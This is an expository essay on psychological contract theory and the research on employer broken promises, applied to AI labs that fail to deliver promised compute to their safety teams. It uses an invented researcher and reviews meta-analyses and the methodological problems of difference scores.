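# Broken promises of safety resources at AI labs and the psychological contract with staff

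## What a psychological contract is and how it is broken

When an AI lab promises its safety team computing power and then delivers less, members of the team may lose trust in the lab, work less hard or leave. It is not obvious how much of this comes from the missing computing power and how much from the broken promise. Organisational researchers have studied employers' broken promises to staff for decades. Their central concept is the psychological contract, which is an employee's beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other, whether or not anyone has written them down.

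An AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company, or part of one, that develops large artificial intelligence models. A lab's safety team works to find, study or reduce the dangers of its systems. Compute means processing capacity, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. The people who train new models, the people who run products for customers and the safety team all share the same chips, so a manager who gives more to one group usually has less for the others.

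A safety researcher without compute cannot run most of the experiments that make up the job. To test whether a training method makes a model more honest, researchers have to train models with and without it, and repeat the runs because a single one may mislead. To build a monitor that catches a model's bad behaviour, they have to run both the model and the monitor on thousands of tasks. Small models take little compute to study, but some dangerous abilities appear only in large ones. Labs usually keep their most capable models on machines they control, so an outside grant is a poor substitute for the lab's own compute. A lab that promises compute, as OpenAI did in 2023 with its pledge of 20%, is therefore offering researchers the means to do their work. Organisational researchers would class this promise as an inducement, their term for anything an employer promises or gives in return for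 work, including pay, training and autonomy.

### From Argyris to Rousseau

The idea that employment is an exchange is older than the term "psychological contract". *Psychological contracts* (Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall, 2008) traces the idea to Chester Barnard, who argued in 1938 that people stay with an organisation only while its rewards are adequate, and to James March and Herbert Simon, who in 1958 described employment as a trade of inducements for contributions. Chris Argyris coined the term in 1960 to describe an unspoken understanding between a group of workers and their foreman. The workers kept productivity high and grievances low, and in return they had acceptable wages, secure jobs and a foreman who mostly did not interfere with the group's norms.

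Harry Levinson and his colleagues widened the concept in 1962. They interviewed 874 employees, who talked about some expectations as if the employer had a duty to meet them. These expectations covered intangible things as well as wages, and people were not always aware of holding them. Levinson's group thought the expectations came from people's needs. In 1965, Edgar Schein cared most about whether the two sides' expectations matched, so he wanted researchers to study the organisation's view as closely as the employee's.

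Most current research follows a 1989 article by Denise Rousseau, which redefined the psychological contract as an individual employee's beliefs about mutual obligations. These beliefs arise because the employee thinks the employer has made a promise, either in words or by its conduct. The employee only has to believe there is an agreement, and the employer need not share that belief. *Managing the Psychological Contract* (Rousseau, 2011) adds that the organisation shapes these beliefs, which would be hard to say of needs that people bring from elsewhere.

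An employer can therefore create a psychological contract without meaning to, through a recruiter's remark, an email from a senior manager, or what employees see earlier recruits receive when they ask for equipment. Nor can anyone tell from a lab's announcement whether an employee perceives a breach. The lab may have kept to the exact wording of the announcement while half its safety team believes it broke its promise.

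This definition makes it hard to identify who holds the employer's side of the contract. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall report that researchers have long disagreed about who represents the employer. Some study the immediate manager, who has the most contact with staff, and others study senior managers, who decide what the organisation can offer. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall favour the view that an employee may have a separate relationship with each. At an AI lab, the chief executive might announce a share of compute, a research director might explain it to a candidate, and an infrastructure group might allocate the chips. The candidate is likely to think of all three as "the lab".

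### Promises, obligations and expectations

An expectation is a belief about what will or should happen, and it can rest on past experience alone. In this research, a promise is an employee's belief that a particular thing will happen because somebody said so or behaved in a way that implied it. In Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall's example, an employee who thinks a promotion will probably come at some point has an expectation, while one whose manager has said that promotion will follow once performance reaches a certain level has a promise. An obligation is what one side believes the other is bound to do. It may come from a promise, a moral conviction, or habits the employee learned in an earlier job.

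A safety researcher may expect plenty of compute because her lab is rich, believe that any company building dangerous systems has a moral obligation to spend heavily on safety, and remember the research director naming a figure for compute. On the strict usage that Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall report, the psychological contract includes only obligations that come from an explicit or implicit promise, so only the belief based on the director's figure clearly qualifies.

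Researchers used to ask mainly about expectations but later moved towards promises and obligations, according to *Same Words, Different Worlds*, a study of how researchers and employees understand these terms. The shift is incomplete. Cassar, Briner and Buttigieg, in *What's in a broken promissory obligation?*, define breach as the failure to fulfil a bundle of obligations, but their questionnaire measures the size of a breach by asking whether pay, training and other items fall below what the employee expects. An employee who was never promised anything could therefore report a large breach. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall object to treating unmet expectations as equivalent to broken promises. Someone studying broken promises would want to know whether the two have the same effect.

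### Transactional, relational and ideological contracts

Researchers distinguish transactional from relational psychological contracts. A transactional contract covers specific, mainly economic terms over a limited period, such as high pay for high performance. A relational contract is open-ended, changes as the relationship develops and includes intangibles, such as loyalty in return for job security. Rousseau treated the two as ends of one scale. The distinction is clear in theory but has been hard to apply, because some items don't fit consistently into one category. Researchers have classified training, for example, as transactional, as relational and as a separate dimension. Compute would probably be hard to classify too. A fixed number of chips for twelve months looks transactional, while a general understanding that the lab will support a person's research as it grows looks relational.

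In *Violations of principle* (2003), Thompson and Bunderson argued that both kinds leave out the cause an organisation serves, which is another reason people work for it. They called an employer's commitment to a cause "ideological currency" when the employer offers it as part of what staff receive for their work. In an ideological contract, the employee believes that the organisation owes a credible commitment to some principle, and that they owe a contribution to its ability to promote that principle. In *Serving the cause when my organization does not* (2022), Deng, Coyle-Shapiro and colleagues point out that the sociologist Peter Blau noticed in 1964 that people find it rewarding in itself to advance an ideal. Later researchers had mostly ignored his remark.

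People can be angry about a breach that doesn't affect their own salary, job or prospects, and the theory has to explain why. Deng and colleagues give the example of a hospital that fails to promote public health. The doctors are still paid, but the patients lose out. A zookeeper is in a similar position when management pursues profit and neglects the animals.

Part of the explanation is that an employer's commitment to a cause can be part of what employees receive for working there. If so, an employer that drops the cause takes back part of the bargain, even if it still pays them in full. The clearest example is someone who turned down a better-paid job to work on the mission, but the same applies to anyone who put in effort on the understanding that it would help patients, animals or the public.

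The other part concerns how people see themselves. Work for a cause can give people a sense of purpose, and many believed in the cause before they joined and chose the employer because of it. Thompson and Bunderson therefore described the breach of an ideological contract as a threat to the employee's self-concept. Deng and colleagues add that employees often feel ashamed when their organisation violates a value that society considers important. After such a breach, even a safety researcher with a generous salary and an excellent office may feel that her name and work have lent credibility to a company that does not take the danger seriously.

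A promise of compute can belong to more than one type of psychological contract. A researcher needs compute to do her work, and without it she publishes less and her career suffers. The promise is also evidence of how much the lab cares about safety, because chips are expensive and other groups want them. A lab that withholds the compute may therefore break a transactional or relational contract and an ideological one at the same time. This makes employees' reactions harder to predict, since Deng and colleagues expect them to respond quite differently to a breach that harms a cause than to one that harms themselves.

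### From an undelivered promise to a feeling of betrayal

Until the late 1990s, researchers used "breach" and "violation" as synonyms. Morrison and Robinson (1997), in *When employees feel betrayed*, separated them. A breach is an employee's judgement that the organisation has failed to deliver something it owed. Violation is the anger and sense of betrayal that may follow. Rousseau reports an average correlation of 0.59 between the two, so differences in one account for only about a third of the differences in the other. Many employees evidently perceive a breach without feeling betrayed.

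Morrison and Robinson's model describes the steps between an undelivered promise and anger. In an invented example, Ruth joins an AI lab's safety team after the research director tells her that the team will have 1,000 chips throughout her first year. Six months later, the team has 300.

The model begins with the reason for the gap. The lab may have reneged, meaning it knew what it had promised and did not deliver. Reneging can come from inability, as when a supplier ships the chips late or the lab runs short of money, or from unwillingness, as when the chips arrive and management gives them to a product launch. Rousseau reads *The development of psychological contract breach and violation* (Robinson and Morrison, 2000), a study of 147 managers, as showing that employers often break psychological contracts knowingly. With compute, inability and unwillingness are hard to tell apart, because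 a lab that says it cannot find 700 chips for Ruth's team generally owns many more and has given something else priority.

Alternatively, the two sides may have understood the promise differently from the start, which is termed incongruence in the model. The director may have meant 1,000 chips at busy times, or 1,000 that two teams would share. A promised percentage is easy to misunderstand because the listener has to assume what it is a percentage of, as of what date, and over how long a period the lab will deliver it. Rousseau notes that just when employees are paying attention, the employer may say nothing, send mixed signals, or leave the talking to an agent who sees things differently. Spelling everything out may not fully prevent misunderstanding. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall describe a study of job interviews between parents and live-in nannies, where implicit discussion did more for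 mutual understanding and trust than explicit discussion.

Ruth then has to notice the gap. Morrison and Robinson use "vigilance" to mean how actively an employee watches whether the employer keeps its promises. An employee who already distrusts the employer, or who is uncertain about the future, watches more closely. A large gap in something important is hard to miss even for an employee who is not watching. Ruth notices because her experiments wait in a queue for days. If she had spent those six months writing up old results, she might not have noticed, and the process would have ended there. It might also have ended if her memory had shifted. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall cite research in which newcomers revised their view of what the employer owed them to fit what they had received, so Ruth could come to recall the 1,000 chips as a hope that the director had expressed. A pledge of a share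 of the whole company's compute is harder to check than a promise like Ruth's, since few employees can see the company's total.

Next she compares what the lab promised with what it delivered. The simplest version is a subtraction, 1,000 minus 300, and researchers who measure breach in this way call the result a difference score. But a promise can fail in more ways than quantity. Cassar and colleagues distinguish five forms, which are easy to translate into chips:

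- delay, if the 1,000 chips arrive in month ten;
- magnitude, if only 300 ever arrive;
- type, if the lab supplies 1,000 chips of an old and slow model;
- inequity, if comparable teams receive their full allocation and Ruth's does not;
- imbalance, if Ruth puts far more into the lab than she gets back.

Cassar and colleagues surveyed 420 workers at a car-parts factory and found that scores on all five rose and fell together closely enough to reflect a single underlying judgement. A second survey of 189 people gave the same result. Cassar and colleagues concluded that the five are aspects of one experience and that a single incident often involves several of them.

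Imbalance has a special place in the model, because Morrison and Robinson define breach in relation to the employee's own contributions. One can write the comparison as an inequality. Ruth will tend to perceive a breach if

(what the lab delivered ÷ what it promised) < (what Ruth delivered ÷ what she promised)

The left side is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3. Suppose Ruth had promised to finish four studies by now. If she has finished all four, the right side is 1, and the lab has clearly delivered less of what it promised than she has. If she has finished one, the right side is 0.25, and she may decide that neither party has much to complain about. In practice, though, she may have finished only one because she lacked chips. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall cite an argument that employees overestimate what they contribute and underestimate what their inducements cost the employer. Both errors would make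 employees more likely to perceive a breach.

Ruth judges that the lab has breached the contract if the gap is large enough to matter to her. She would probably overlook a shortfall that left her with 950 chips. If she trusts the director, she may overlook even a large gap for a while, since people in long relationships don't check every week whether each side has done its part. At 300 chips after six months, with all four studies done, she concludes that the lab has not kept its word. So far she has only reached a conclusion, and she could still be quite calm about it.

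Whether Ruth stays calm depends on why she thinks the breach happened and whether she thinks the lab treated her team fairly. If the supplier was late, the director told everyone the day he found out, and every group in the company took the same cut, she is disappointed, and the process probably stops. If she instead learns from a friend in another department that the chips arrived in March and management gave them to a product team without telling hers, she has grounds to think that the lab chose to break its promise and then hid it, even though she has the same 300 chips in both cases. Coyle-Shapiro and Parzefall cite research in which responses to breach depended on how fair the procedure was and how considerately managers behaved, and other research in which people reacted more strongly the more the promise mattered to them.

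In the second case, Ruth feels violation. Its strength may also depend on how she got on with the lab beforehand. Dulac and colleagues (2008), in *Not all responses to breach are the same*, found that the link between breach and violation varied with how well employees thought the organisation supported them and with the quality of their relationship with their supervisor. They also found that violation accounted for the whole effect of breach on commitment and trust, but for only part of its effect on plans to leave. So a breach can lead a researcher to leave even if it doesn't make her angry. Ruth may just realise that she cannot do her research on 300 chips and start looking for a place where she can.

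### How employees respond

The usual terms for how people respond to a broken promise come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished leaving, speaking up and staying loyal. Later writers added withdrawing effort. Ruth could do any of these, or all of them over a year.

The standard reason for expecting Ruth to leave or work less comes from social exchange theory, which Blau and the sociologist Alvin Gouldner developed in the 1960s. People feel bound to return what they receive, so when an employer gives less than it owes, employees restore the balance by giving less themselves, or they end the exchange. *Moderating effects of national culture on the psychological contract breach* (2021), a meta-analysis of 134 studies, starts from this reasoning and distinguishes turnover intention, a person's stated plan to leave, from actual turnover, the departure itself. Ruth may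 plan to leave but stay because of a visa, a mortgage or shares she would forfeit, or because few other employers could give her more compute.

Speaking up can mean a question to the director, a memo to the board or a statement to the press. The Institute for PR, summarising research on dissent for managers, reports that how employees express dissent, and what response they want from their manager, depend on whether they think the employer broke its promise deliberately. It advises managers who cannot make up the loss to work out a solution with their staff. For Ruth's director, that might mean agreeing with staff which experiments should get the 300 chips first.

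Loyalty in this scheme means staying and trusting that things will improve. It is hard to observe, because an employee who is waiting patiently looks much like one who never noticed the breach. Some employees go further and do more than before. Bankins observed in a 2012 doctoral thesis that the field had concentrated on harmful reactions, although recent work had also found constructive ones. Deng and colleagues offer an explanation for constructive reactions to a breach that harms a cause, which they tested on hospital staff. In their account, the employee broods on the abandoned principle, reaffirms the values behind it and then tries to make up for the employer's failure, either by taking more initiative on behalf of the people the cause serves or by improving their own skills. It is doubtful how far this applies to Ruth. A doctor whose hospital neglects the poor can spend longer with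 poor patients, but extra hours will not give Ruth the other 700 chips. She could still choose experiments that need less compute, or spend the time persuading colleagues who have compute to take up safety questions.

Employees who withdraw effort do only what the job strictly requires, and much research explains this as a way of getting even. LSE Business Review's *When firms break promises employees may pay* (2018) offers a different explanation, that a broken promise drains employees' mental energy and the exhausted employees then harm others unintentionally. This would explain why co-workers and clients, who broke no promise, also suffer. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since an apology might satisfy an employee who wants to get even but do little for one who is worn out.

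### Does the promise itself matter?

None of this yet shows that the promise itself does any harm. A safety researcher who is short of chips, as Ruth is, has reason to be unhappy whatever anyone told her. Suppose a second lab has a similar team, with the same needs and the same 300 chips, but never promised it anything. Two hypotheses differ on how the teams will compare.

If the added-harm hypothesis is right, Ruth's team will react worse. A broken promise gives staff a reason to doubt everything else their employer says, and they may take it as a sign of how little their work counts. Rousseau argued that breaking a promise does more harm than keeping it does good, because a broken promise is hard to repair. Conway, Guest and Trenberth later tested this in *Testing the differential effects of changes in psychological contract breach and fulfillment* (2011), using two surveys that followed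 employees over time.

If the shortfall hypothesis is right, the two teams will react alike, because both need more than 300 chips. The shortfall is the gap between what staff need for their work and what they get. Ruth may mention the promise when she explains why she is unhappy, but she would be just as unhappy if no one had made it.

A simple equation states the disagreement exactly:

harm = a + b × delivered + c × promised

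Here "harm" stands for lost trust, lost effort or plans to leave, and a, b and c are numbers a researcher estimates from data. Both sides expect b to be negative, since more chips mean less harm. They disagree about c, which is positive under the added-harm hypothesis and zero under the shortfall hypothesis. A positive c means that, among teams that received the same amount, those promised more are worse off.

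A difference score cannot by itself show whether people are reacting to a broken promise or to how little they received. Suppose three teams were each promised 1,000 chips and received 900, 500 and 100. Their difference scores are 100, 500 and 900, so the score rises exactly as the delivery falls. If the third team is the angriest, the cause may be the broken promise or the fact that it has only 100 chips. To tell these apart, a researcher has to vary the promise and the delivery independently, or at least measure each one separately.

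The answer also affects what a lab should promise when it hires. Suppose a lab can spare only 300 chips. If the shortfall hypothesis is right, promising 1,000 may attract better recruits and will leave them no unhappier than if the lab had promised 300. If the added-harm hypothesis is right, the broken promise will hurt the lab later, and it would have done better to promise 300.

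## Surveys that relate perceived breach to trust, commitment and plans to leave

Most of the evidence on how employees react to broken promises comes from questionnaires. Researchers ask the staff of a hospital, a hotel or a call centre whether their employer has kept its promises, how far they trust management, how attached they feel to the organisation and whether they plan to leave. They score the answers on each topic and calculate whether people with high scores for breach tend to have low scores for trust. In most of these surveys, each person answers all the questions in one sitting.

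Researchers commonly measure breach with a global scale, which covers promises in general. QIC-WD's *Psychological Contract Breach*, a 2020 research summary for child-welfare agencies, gives the example of asking employees whether their employer has fulfilled all the promises it made during hiring. A composite measure instead covers particular inducements separately, such as pay, training, promotion and job security. Some researchers also ask how important each item is and weight the answers accordingly.

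Neither approach works very well for Ruth, the safety researcher who was promised 1,000 chips and got 300. A standard list of inducements would probably leave out compute, because few employers promise it. A global scale would capture her complaint, but she might score the same as a colleague who was promised a promotion and never got it.

Researchers have not settled on one questionnaire to measure perceived breach. Topa, Aranda-Carmena and De-Maria (2022), in *Psychological Contract Breach and Outcomes*, reviewed eight earlier reviews and noted that some researchers ask staff how far the employer has kept its promises, some ask whether it has kept them well enough, and others ask staff to compare what they were promised with what they received. Each question combines the promise and the delivery in a single answer, so researchers cannot tell from a high score which of the two bothers the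 respondent.

### What the pooled surveys found

A survey of 200 people can give a misleading result by chance, so researchers combine many surveys in a meta-analysis, which averages their correlations and usually gives larger samples more weight. A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0, someone's breach score doesn't help predict their trust in management, and at −1 or 1 it predicts their trust perfectly.

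In *The Impact of Psychological Contract Breach on Work-Related Outcomes*, Zhao, Wayne and colleagues (2007) found that breach was related to feelings of violation, mistrust, job satisfaction, commitment to the organisation, intention to leave, job performance and "organisational citizenship behaviour" (voluntary help beyond the job). They found no relationship with actual turnover, the eighth outcome they examined.

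In *The Impact of Economic Factors on the Relationships Between Psychological Contract Breach*, Jayaweera, Bal and colleagues repeated the exercise with many more surveys, keeping 95 samples from the 2,897 studies they found published between 1990 and 2018. The same team's *Moderating effects of national culture on the psychological contract breach and outcome* reports a total of 134 studies, but this counts a survey once for each outcome it covers: 61 for turnover intention, 34 for job performance, 33 for citizenship behaviour and 6 for actual turnover. The two papers report the same averages, so they do not count as separate confirmations. Jayaweera, Bal and colleagues added 64 studies of commitment, covering 30,393 employees, in *Psychological Contract Breach, Job Attitude and Behaviours Across Cultures* (2020).

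The table gives the average correlation between breach and each outcome, with the number of samples in brackets where it is known.

| Outcome | Zhao and colleagues | Jayaweera and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | 0.65 | not studied |
| Commitment | −0.38 | −0.35 (64) |
| Turnover intention | 0.42 (22) | 0.34 (61) |
| Job performance | −0.24 (16) | −0.22 (34) |
| Citizenship behaviour | −0.14 (21) | −0.24 (33) |
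| Actual turnover | 0.06 (5) | 0.18 (6) |

Perceived breach correlates far more strongly with mistrust than with anything else in the table. This is unsurprising, since someone who thinks their employer breaks promises has a reason not to trust it.

The correlation of 0.34 with turnover intention means that differences in perceived breach account for about 12% (0.34 squared) of the variation in how strongly people plan to leave. Suppose staff rate their plans to leave from 1 to 5, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Employees whose breach score is one standard deviation above average would score 3.34 on average, and those one standard deviation below would score 2.66. That is a real difference, but many employees with high breach scores have no plans to leave, and many with low scores are looking for another job.

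Most of the apparent fall from 0.42 to 0.34 between the two meta-analyses comes from how much each team adjusted its average. Random error in people's answers makes correlations look weaker than they are, so both teams adjusted theirs upwards. Before the adjustment, the averages were 0.34 and 0.32, so the fall does not mean that employees became more forgiving.

Correlations also vary widely around the averages. Jayaweera and colleagues estimate that in 90% of settings the true correlation between breach and turnover intention lies between 0.02 and 0.70. It was 0.75 in one of their samples, of 226 tourist hotel employees, and 0.01 in another, of 779 people. The sample most like a safety team may be the 283 doctors in a 2001 study, since doctors also tend to have professional ideals about what their work is for. Their correlation was 0.34, the same as the overall average.

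It is unclear whether the kind of promise matters. According to QIC-WD, Zhao's team found that breaches of transactional promises, such as pay, were more closely related to commitment, while breaches of relational promises, such as personal support, were more closely related to job satisfaction and turnover intention. Jayaweera and colleagues found almost no difference for turnover intention, but they had only two samples to test this. A promise of compute could be either type, so these results are of little use for predicting how a safety team will react.

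### Plans to leave and actual departures

The finding that breach was unrelated to actual turnover rests on five samples totaling 730 people. The average correlation was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.23. There were too few surveys to settle whether breach is related to actual turnover, because the interval is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly substantial one.

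Jayaweera and colleagues reported a statistically significant correlation of 0.18 across six samples totalling 6,869 people. That figure is probably too high, because it lies outside their own confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.12. The six correlations in their appendix range from −0.02 to 0.32, and their average weighted by sample size is about 0.10, which falls inside the interval.

Even that figure depends heavily on one sample of 6,001 air force personnel, about seven-eighths of all participants, in which the correlation was 0.09. People in the armed forces often cannot resign at short notice, and Jayaweera's team warn that this sample may not represent a national population. The other five samples, with 878 people in total, have an average correlation of about 0.14. The team calculate that two more studies that found no correlation would make the overall result statistically insignificant.

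The later work therefore points to a weak relationship between breach and leaving that the earlier work could not detect. A weak correlation can still matter to an employer. Suppose a company has 200 employees, half of whom perceive a breach, and 20 people leave during the year. A correlation of 0.10 would mean that 13 of the leavers had perceived a breach and 7 had not. Employees who perceived a breach would be almost twice as likely to leave, although 87 of them would still be there at the end of the year.

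Many people who plan to leave never do, because something ties them to the job or because they calm down. Someone who ticks "I often think about leaving" may be expressing annoyance more than reporting a plan. If a lab surveyed its safety team after a broken promise and half said they intended to leave, it should not expect half to go.

### Age and national culture

Bal, De Lange and colleagues (2008), in *Psychological contract breach and job attitudes*, pooled 60 studies to find out whether younger workers react more strongly to breach. Breach was more strongly related to trust and commitment among younger workers. Contrary to the team's expectations, its relationship with job satisfaction was stronger among older workers.

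The pattern does not seem reliable. Bal, de Lange and Jansen also published a meta-analysis in a Dutch journal, with 76 studies and 28,773 respondents, and found the reverse on all three outcomes. Breach was more closely related to trust and commitment among older workers, and to job satisfaction among younger ones. A lab with a young safety team cannot conclude much from either result.

The evidence on culture is a little firmer. *Moderating effects of national culture on the psychological contract breach and outcome* scored each sample on its country's culture, including how far the country's institutions reward people for acting as a group, and tested whether the correlations varied with those scores. Breach was less closely related to job performance, citizenship behaviour and turnover intention in countries that reward acting as a group. It was more closely related to turnover intention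 in countries that put more emphasis on planning for the future, perhaps because people there see a broken promise as a threat to their careers.

The team tested six features of culture against four outcomes. Ten of the 24 tests were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. But the effects are modest. Jayaweera and colleagues report that scores for rewarding group action accounted for only about 8% of the variation between samples in the correlation with turnover intention. The culture scores are also national averages, so they are a poor guide to a lab that recruits researchers worldwide.

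### One broken promise or a pattern of them

Employees also judge whether their leaders generally do what they say. Researchers call this perceived match between words and deeds behavioural integrity, and it covers far more than the terms of employment. For example, a manager who announces that meetings will start on time and then arrives late has slightly lower behavioural integrity, but hasn't breached the psychological contract.

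*How Leader Alignment of Words and Deeds Affects Followers*, a meta-analysis of 35 samples, compares the two concepts. The researchers expected breach to be more closely related to trust and commitment, because a broken promise about someone's job affects their livelihood and a late meeting does not. They found no support for this:

- For trust, the correlation with behavioural integrity was 0.78, compared with 0.65 between breach and mistrust. The difference was not statistically significant.
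- For commitment, it was 0.56 for behavioural integrity and 0.38 for breach, and this difference was significant.

Behavioural integrity predicts commitment more strongly, but it is unclear whether it predicts trust more strongly. It was also more closely related to citizenship behaviour (0.26, compared with 0.14) and about equally related to job performance.

The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that trusting a leader means being willing to rely on them in future, and judging their behavioural integrity already means judging how reliable they are. A breach, by contrast, is one event that an employee may regard as an exception. The other explanation is that behavioural integrity covers so much, including most broken promises about the job, that its effects add up.

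The correlation may also be high simply because asking staff whether their manager keeps promises and then whether they trust that manager comes close to asking the same question twice. The comparison is also weakened because the figures for breach come from Zhao's meta-analysis, and so from different people in different workplaces. To compare the two properly, a researcher would have to measure both in the same employees, as the paper recommends.

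If the finding holds, a lab's safety staff may judge a compute shortfall partly by what else its leaders have said and done. If Ruth's director has kept every other promise and her chief executive's public statements about safety match what she sees at work, she may treat the missing 700 chips as an isolated lapse. But if the chief executive has also promised a safety review that never took place, the missing chips become another broken promise, and her commitment to the lab may suffer more than it would from the shortfall alone.

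### Limits of surveys taken at one time

A correlation between breach and mistrust does not show that breach causes mistrust. The influence may run the other way, because distrustful employees are more vigilant, in Morrison and Robinson's sense, and so notice more broken promises. Plans to leave could have a similar effect. An employee who has decided to move to another city may look back over her time at the lab and find more to complain about than she did a month earlier.

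A third factor may also cause both perceived breach and the outcomes linked to it. For example, a bad manager can break promises and also make people want to leave for other reasons. QIC-WD suggests that some people's emotional disposition may make them more likely to perceive a breach. Such people might also report lower trust and satisfaction in any job.

Zhao and colleagues tested a causal model in which breach leads to mistrust and feelings of violation. These lower satisfaction and commitment, which in turn affect how people work and whether they leave. The correlations were consistent with the idea that breach affects attitudes and behaviour through feelings. However, when researchers measure everything at the same time, a model with a different causal order may fit equally well, so the result cannot establish which came first.

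Shared-method bias can also arise when the same person answers all the questions in the same way at the same time. Suppose Ruth fills in the form just after a crash has wiped out two days of work. She may give harsher answers about promises, trust and her future at the lab than she would have given an hour later. If enough people do this, breach and mistrust will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Breach has a much weaker correlation with actual departures, which do not depend on anyone's mood when filling in a form. Shared-method bias in the other correlations could explain this difference, but so could the difficulty of leaving a job, so the difference cannot be used to estimate the size of the bias.

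Surveys also leave out people who have already quit. If the six angriest members of a team of twenty resign in the month after a broken promise, a survey the following month reaches only the other fourteen. Those fourteen may be fairly contented, and the correlation between breach and turnover intention will probably look weaker than it was before the resignations.

Pooling more surveys of the same kind does not solve any of these problems. Only 15 of Jayaweera and colleagues' 95 samples came from studies that followed people over time, and they combined the results from different dates into a single correlation. Topa and colleagues describe their own conclusions about the effects of breach as tentative, and also point to contradictory findings among the meta-analyses.

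### Employees with other offers

An employee's reaction to a broken promise presumably depends on where else they could work. Jayaweera and colleagues tested this indirectly, starting from prospect theory, which holds that people try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. Losing a job is a more serious loss when unemployment is high, so they expected staff to put up with more and breach to be less strongly related to plans to leave.

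To check, they looked up the unemployment and inflation rates for each sample's country in the year of the survey. Where they could not find the year, they assumed it was four years before publication. Contrary to their prediction, breach was more closely related to turnover intention when unemployment was higher. They suggest that in hard times employees who perceive a breach keep working well to protect their jobs, while looking harder for another one. As they had predicted, the relationship was weaker when inflation was higher.

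Neither result is strong, as unemployment accounted for 9% of the variation between samples and inflation for 10%. One sample on turnover intention came from a country with 24.8% unemployment and had a high correlation of 0.60. No other sample on turnover intention came from a country with unemployment above 13%, so this one could have a large effect on the trend.

The team also reported that breach was less closely related to poor job performance where unemployment was high, which fits the idea that people are afraid to slack when jobs are scarce. But the coefficient in their table is positive and its test statistic is negative, so one of them must be wrong. They found no reliable effect of unemployment for actual departures, where they had only six samples.

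None of these samples consists of AI researchers, so applying the findings to them is inference. It would be unwise to apply the unemployment result to a safety researcher with several outside offers. Taken literally, the result suggests that breach matters less to people's plans to leave when jobs are plentiful, but a national unemployment rate covers hotel staff and nurses as well as researchers, and a specialist whom three companies want to hire has good prospects whatever the rate is.

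It seems more likely that outside offers narrow the gap between planning to leave and leaving. An employee who has decided to go may stay for years without another offer but can resign the same week with one. A lab that breaks a promise to employees with outside offers should probably expect more departures than the weak correlations in these surveys suggest. It may also see less effort from those who stay, because they have less reason to fear losing their jobs.

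Two things could work against this. First, people with many offers also leave for reasons unrelated to broken promises, such as a higher salary or the chance to start a company. If most of a team leaves within two years anyway, those who perceive a breach may be only slightly more likely to leave than those who do not. Second, most of Ruth's offers may not help her much, since few other employers could supply 1,000 chips.

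## Studies that separate the promise from what was delivered

To find out whether a broken promise does more harm than no promise, a researcher has to compare people who received the same amount. Ruth's team and the team at the second lab both have 300 chips, but only Ruth's team was promised more. A team that was promised 1,000 chips and got them would be a poor comparison, because that team has both a kept promise and 700 more chips.

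Surveys of perceived breach mostly don't separate the effect of a broken promise from the effect of receiving less, since employees who say their employer broke its promises have usually received less than employees who say it kept them. Samantha Montes, a management researcher at the University of Toronto, complained in Metro US's *Lie, break promises* that almost all earlier researchers had mixed the promise with the delivery. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning who hears a promise, or by asking about the promise and the delivery separately, ideally asking about the promise before anyone knows whether the employer will keep it.

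### Why subtraction can give the wrong answer

A researcher who has measured the promise and the delivery separately can estimate this equation:

Y = b0 + b1(promised) + b2(delivered)

This is the earlier equation for harm with its signs reversed, because Y is now a good outcome, such as trust. The constant is b0. The added-harm hypothesis now predicts that b1 is negative, while the shortfall hypothesis still predicts that it is zero.

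A researcher who uses a difference score estimates a simpler equation:

Y = b0 + d(promised − delivered)

Multiplying out the bracket gives d × promised − d × delivered, so b1 = d and b2 = −d whatever the data look like. The researcher has therefore assumed that an extra point of promise hurts exactly as much as an extra point of delivery helps, which is the claim in dispute.

In an invented example, staff rate from 1 to 5 how much compute their lab promised, how much it delivered and how much they trust it. Two teams both rate the delivery at 2, but one rates the promise at 5 and the other at 2. The promises differ by 3 points, so the broken promise changes the first team's trust by 3 × b1. If b1 is −0.35, the team loses 1.05 points of trust, which is a lot on a five-point scale. If b1 is −0.05, it loses 0.15 points, which few managers would notice.

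The table shows trust in both cases. The column for −0.35 uses b2 = 0.35, as a difference score requires, and the column for −0.05 uses b2 = 0.65. The constants are 3 and 1.2 respectively, so both columns give the same trust for a team that rates both promise and delivery at 3.

| Promised | Delivered | Trust if b1 = −0.35 | Trust if b1 = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.95 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
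| 5 | 5 | 3.00 | 4.20 |

Suppose the last column is correct and a researcher analyses the data with a difference score. If promises and deliveries vary equally widely among staff, the best estimate of d will be halfway between −0.05 and −0.65, which is −0.35. The researcher will report that the broken promise lowered the first team's trust by 1.05 points, seven times the true figure, because most of the estimated effect is disappointment with the delivery rather than anger about the promise.

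Another fault of a difference score is that it is zero both for a team that expected little and got little and for a team that expected a lot and got it. It therefore predicts the same trust for both, but the two teams, shown in the bottom two rows, are 1.8 points apart in the last column.

Lambert, Edwards and Cable (2003) recommended that researchers expand the traditional concept of breach. Montes and Irving (2008) followed this up in *Disentangling the Effects of Promised and Delivered Inducements* by surveying 342 full-time temporary employees three times. They looked separately at what happened when an employer delivered less than, as much as, or more than it had promised.

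The employees reacted differently to breaches involving relational inducements, such as support from the organisation, than to those involving transactional ones, such as pay. Trust also played a bigger part in the effects of relational breaches. Underpayment leaves employees worse off whatever they think of their employer's honesty. But if an employer breaks a promise to look after them, they also have less reason to believe that it will do so later, and this loss of trust can do harm of its own. If Ruth sees her chips as part of a general understanding that the lab will support her work, a shortfall should therefore affect her more through lost trust than if she sees them as equipment.

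Montes and Irving had no control group of employees who were promised nothing. They measured what employers had promised, and employers that promise little may differ in other ways from those that promise a lot.

### Three studies by Montes and Zweig

*Do Promises Matter?* (Montes and Zweig, 2009) comes closest to the comparison between Ruth's team and the team at the second lab. It reports two experiments with imaginary jobs, followed by a study of people in real jobs.

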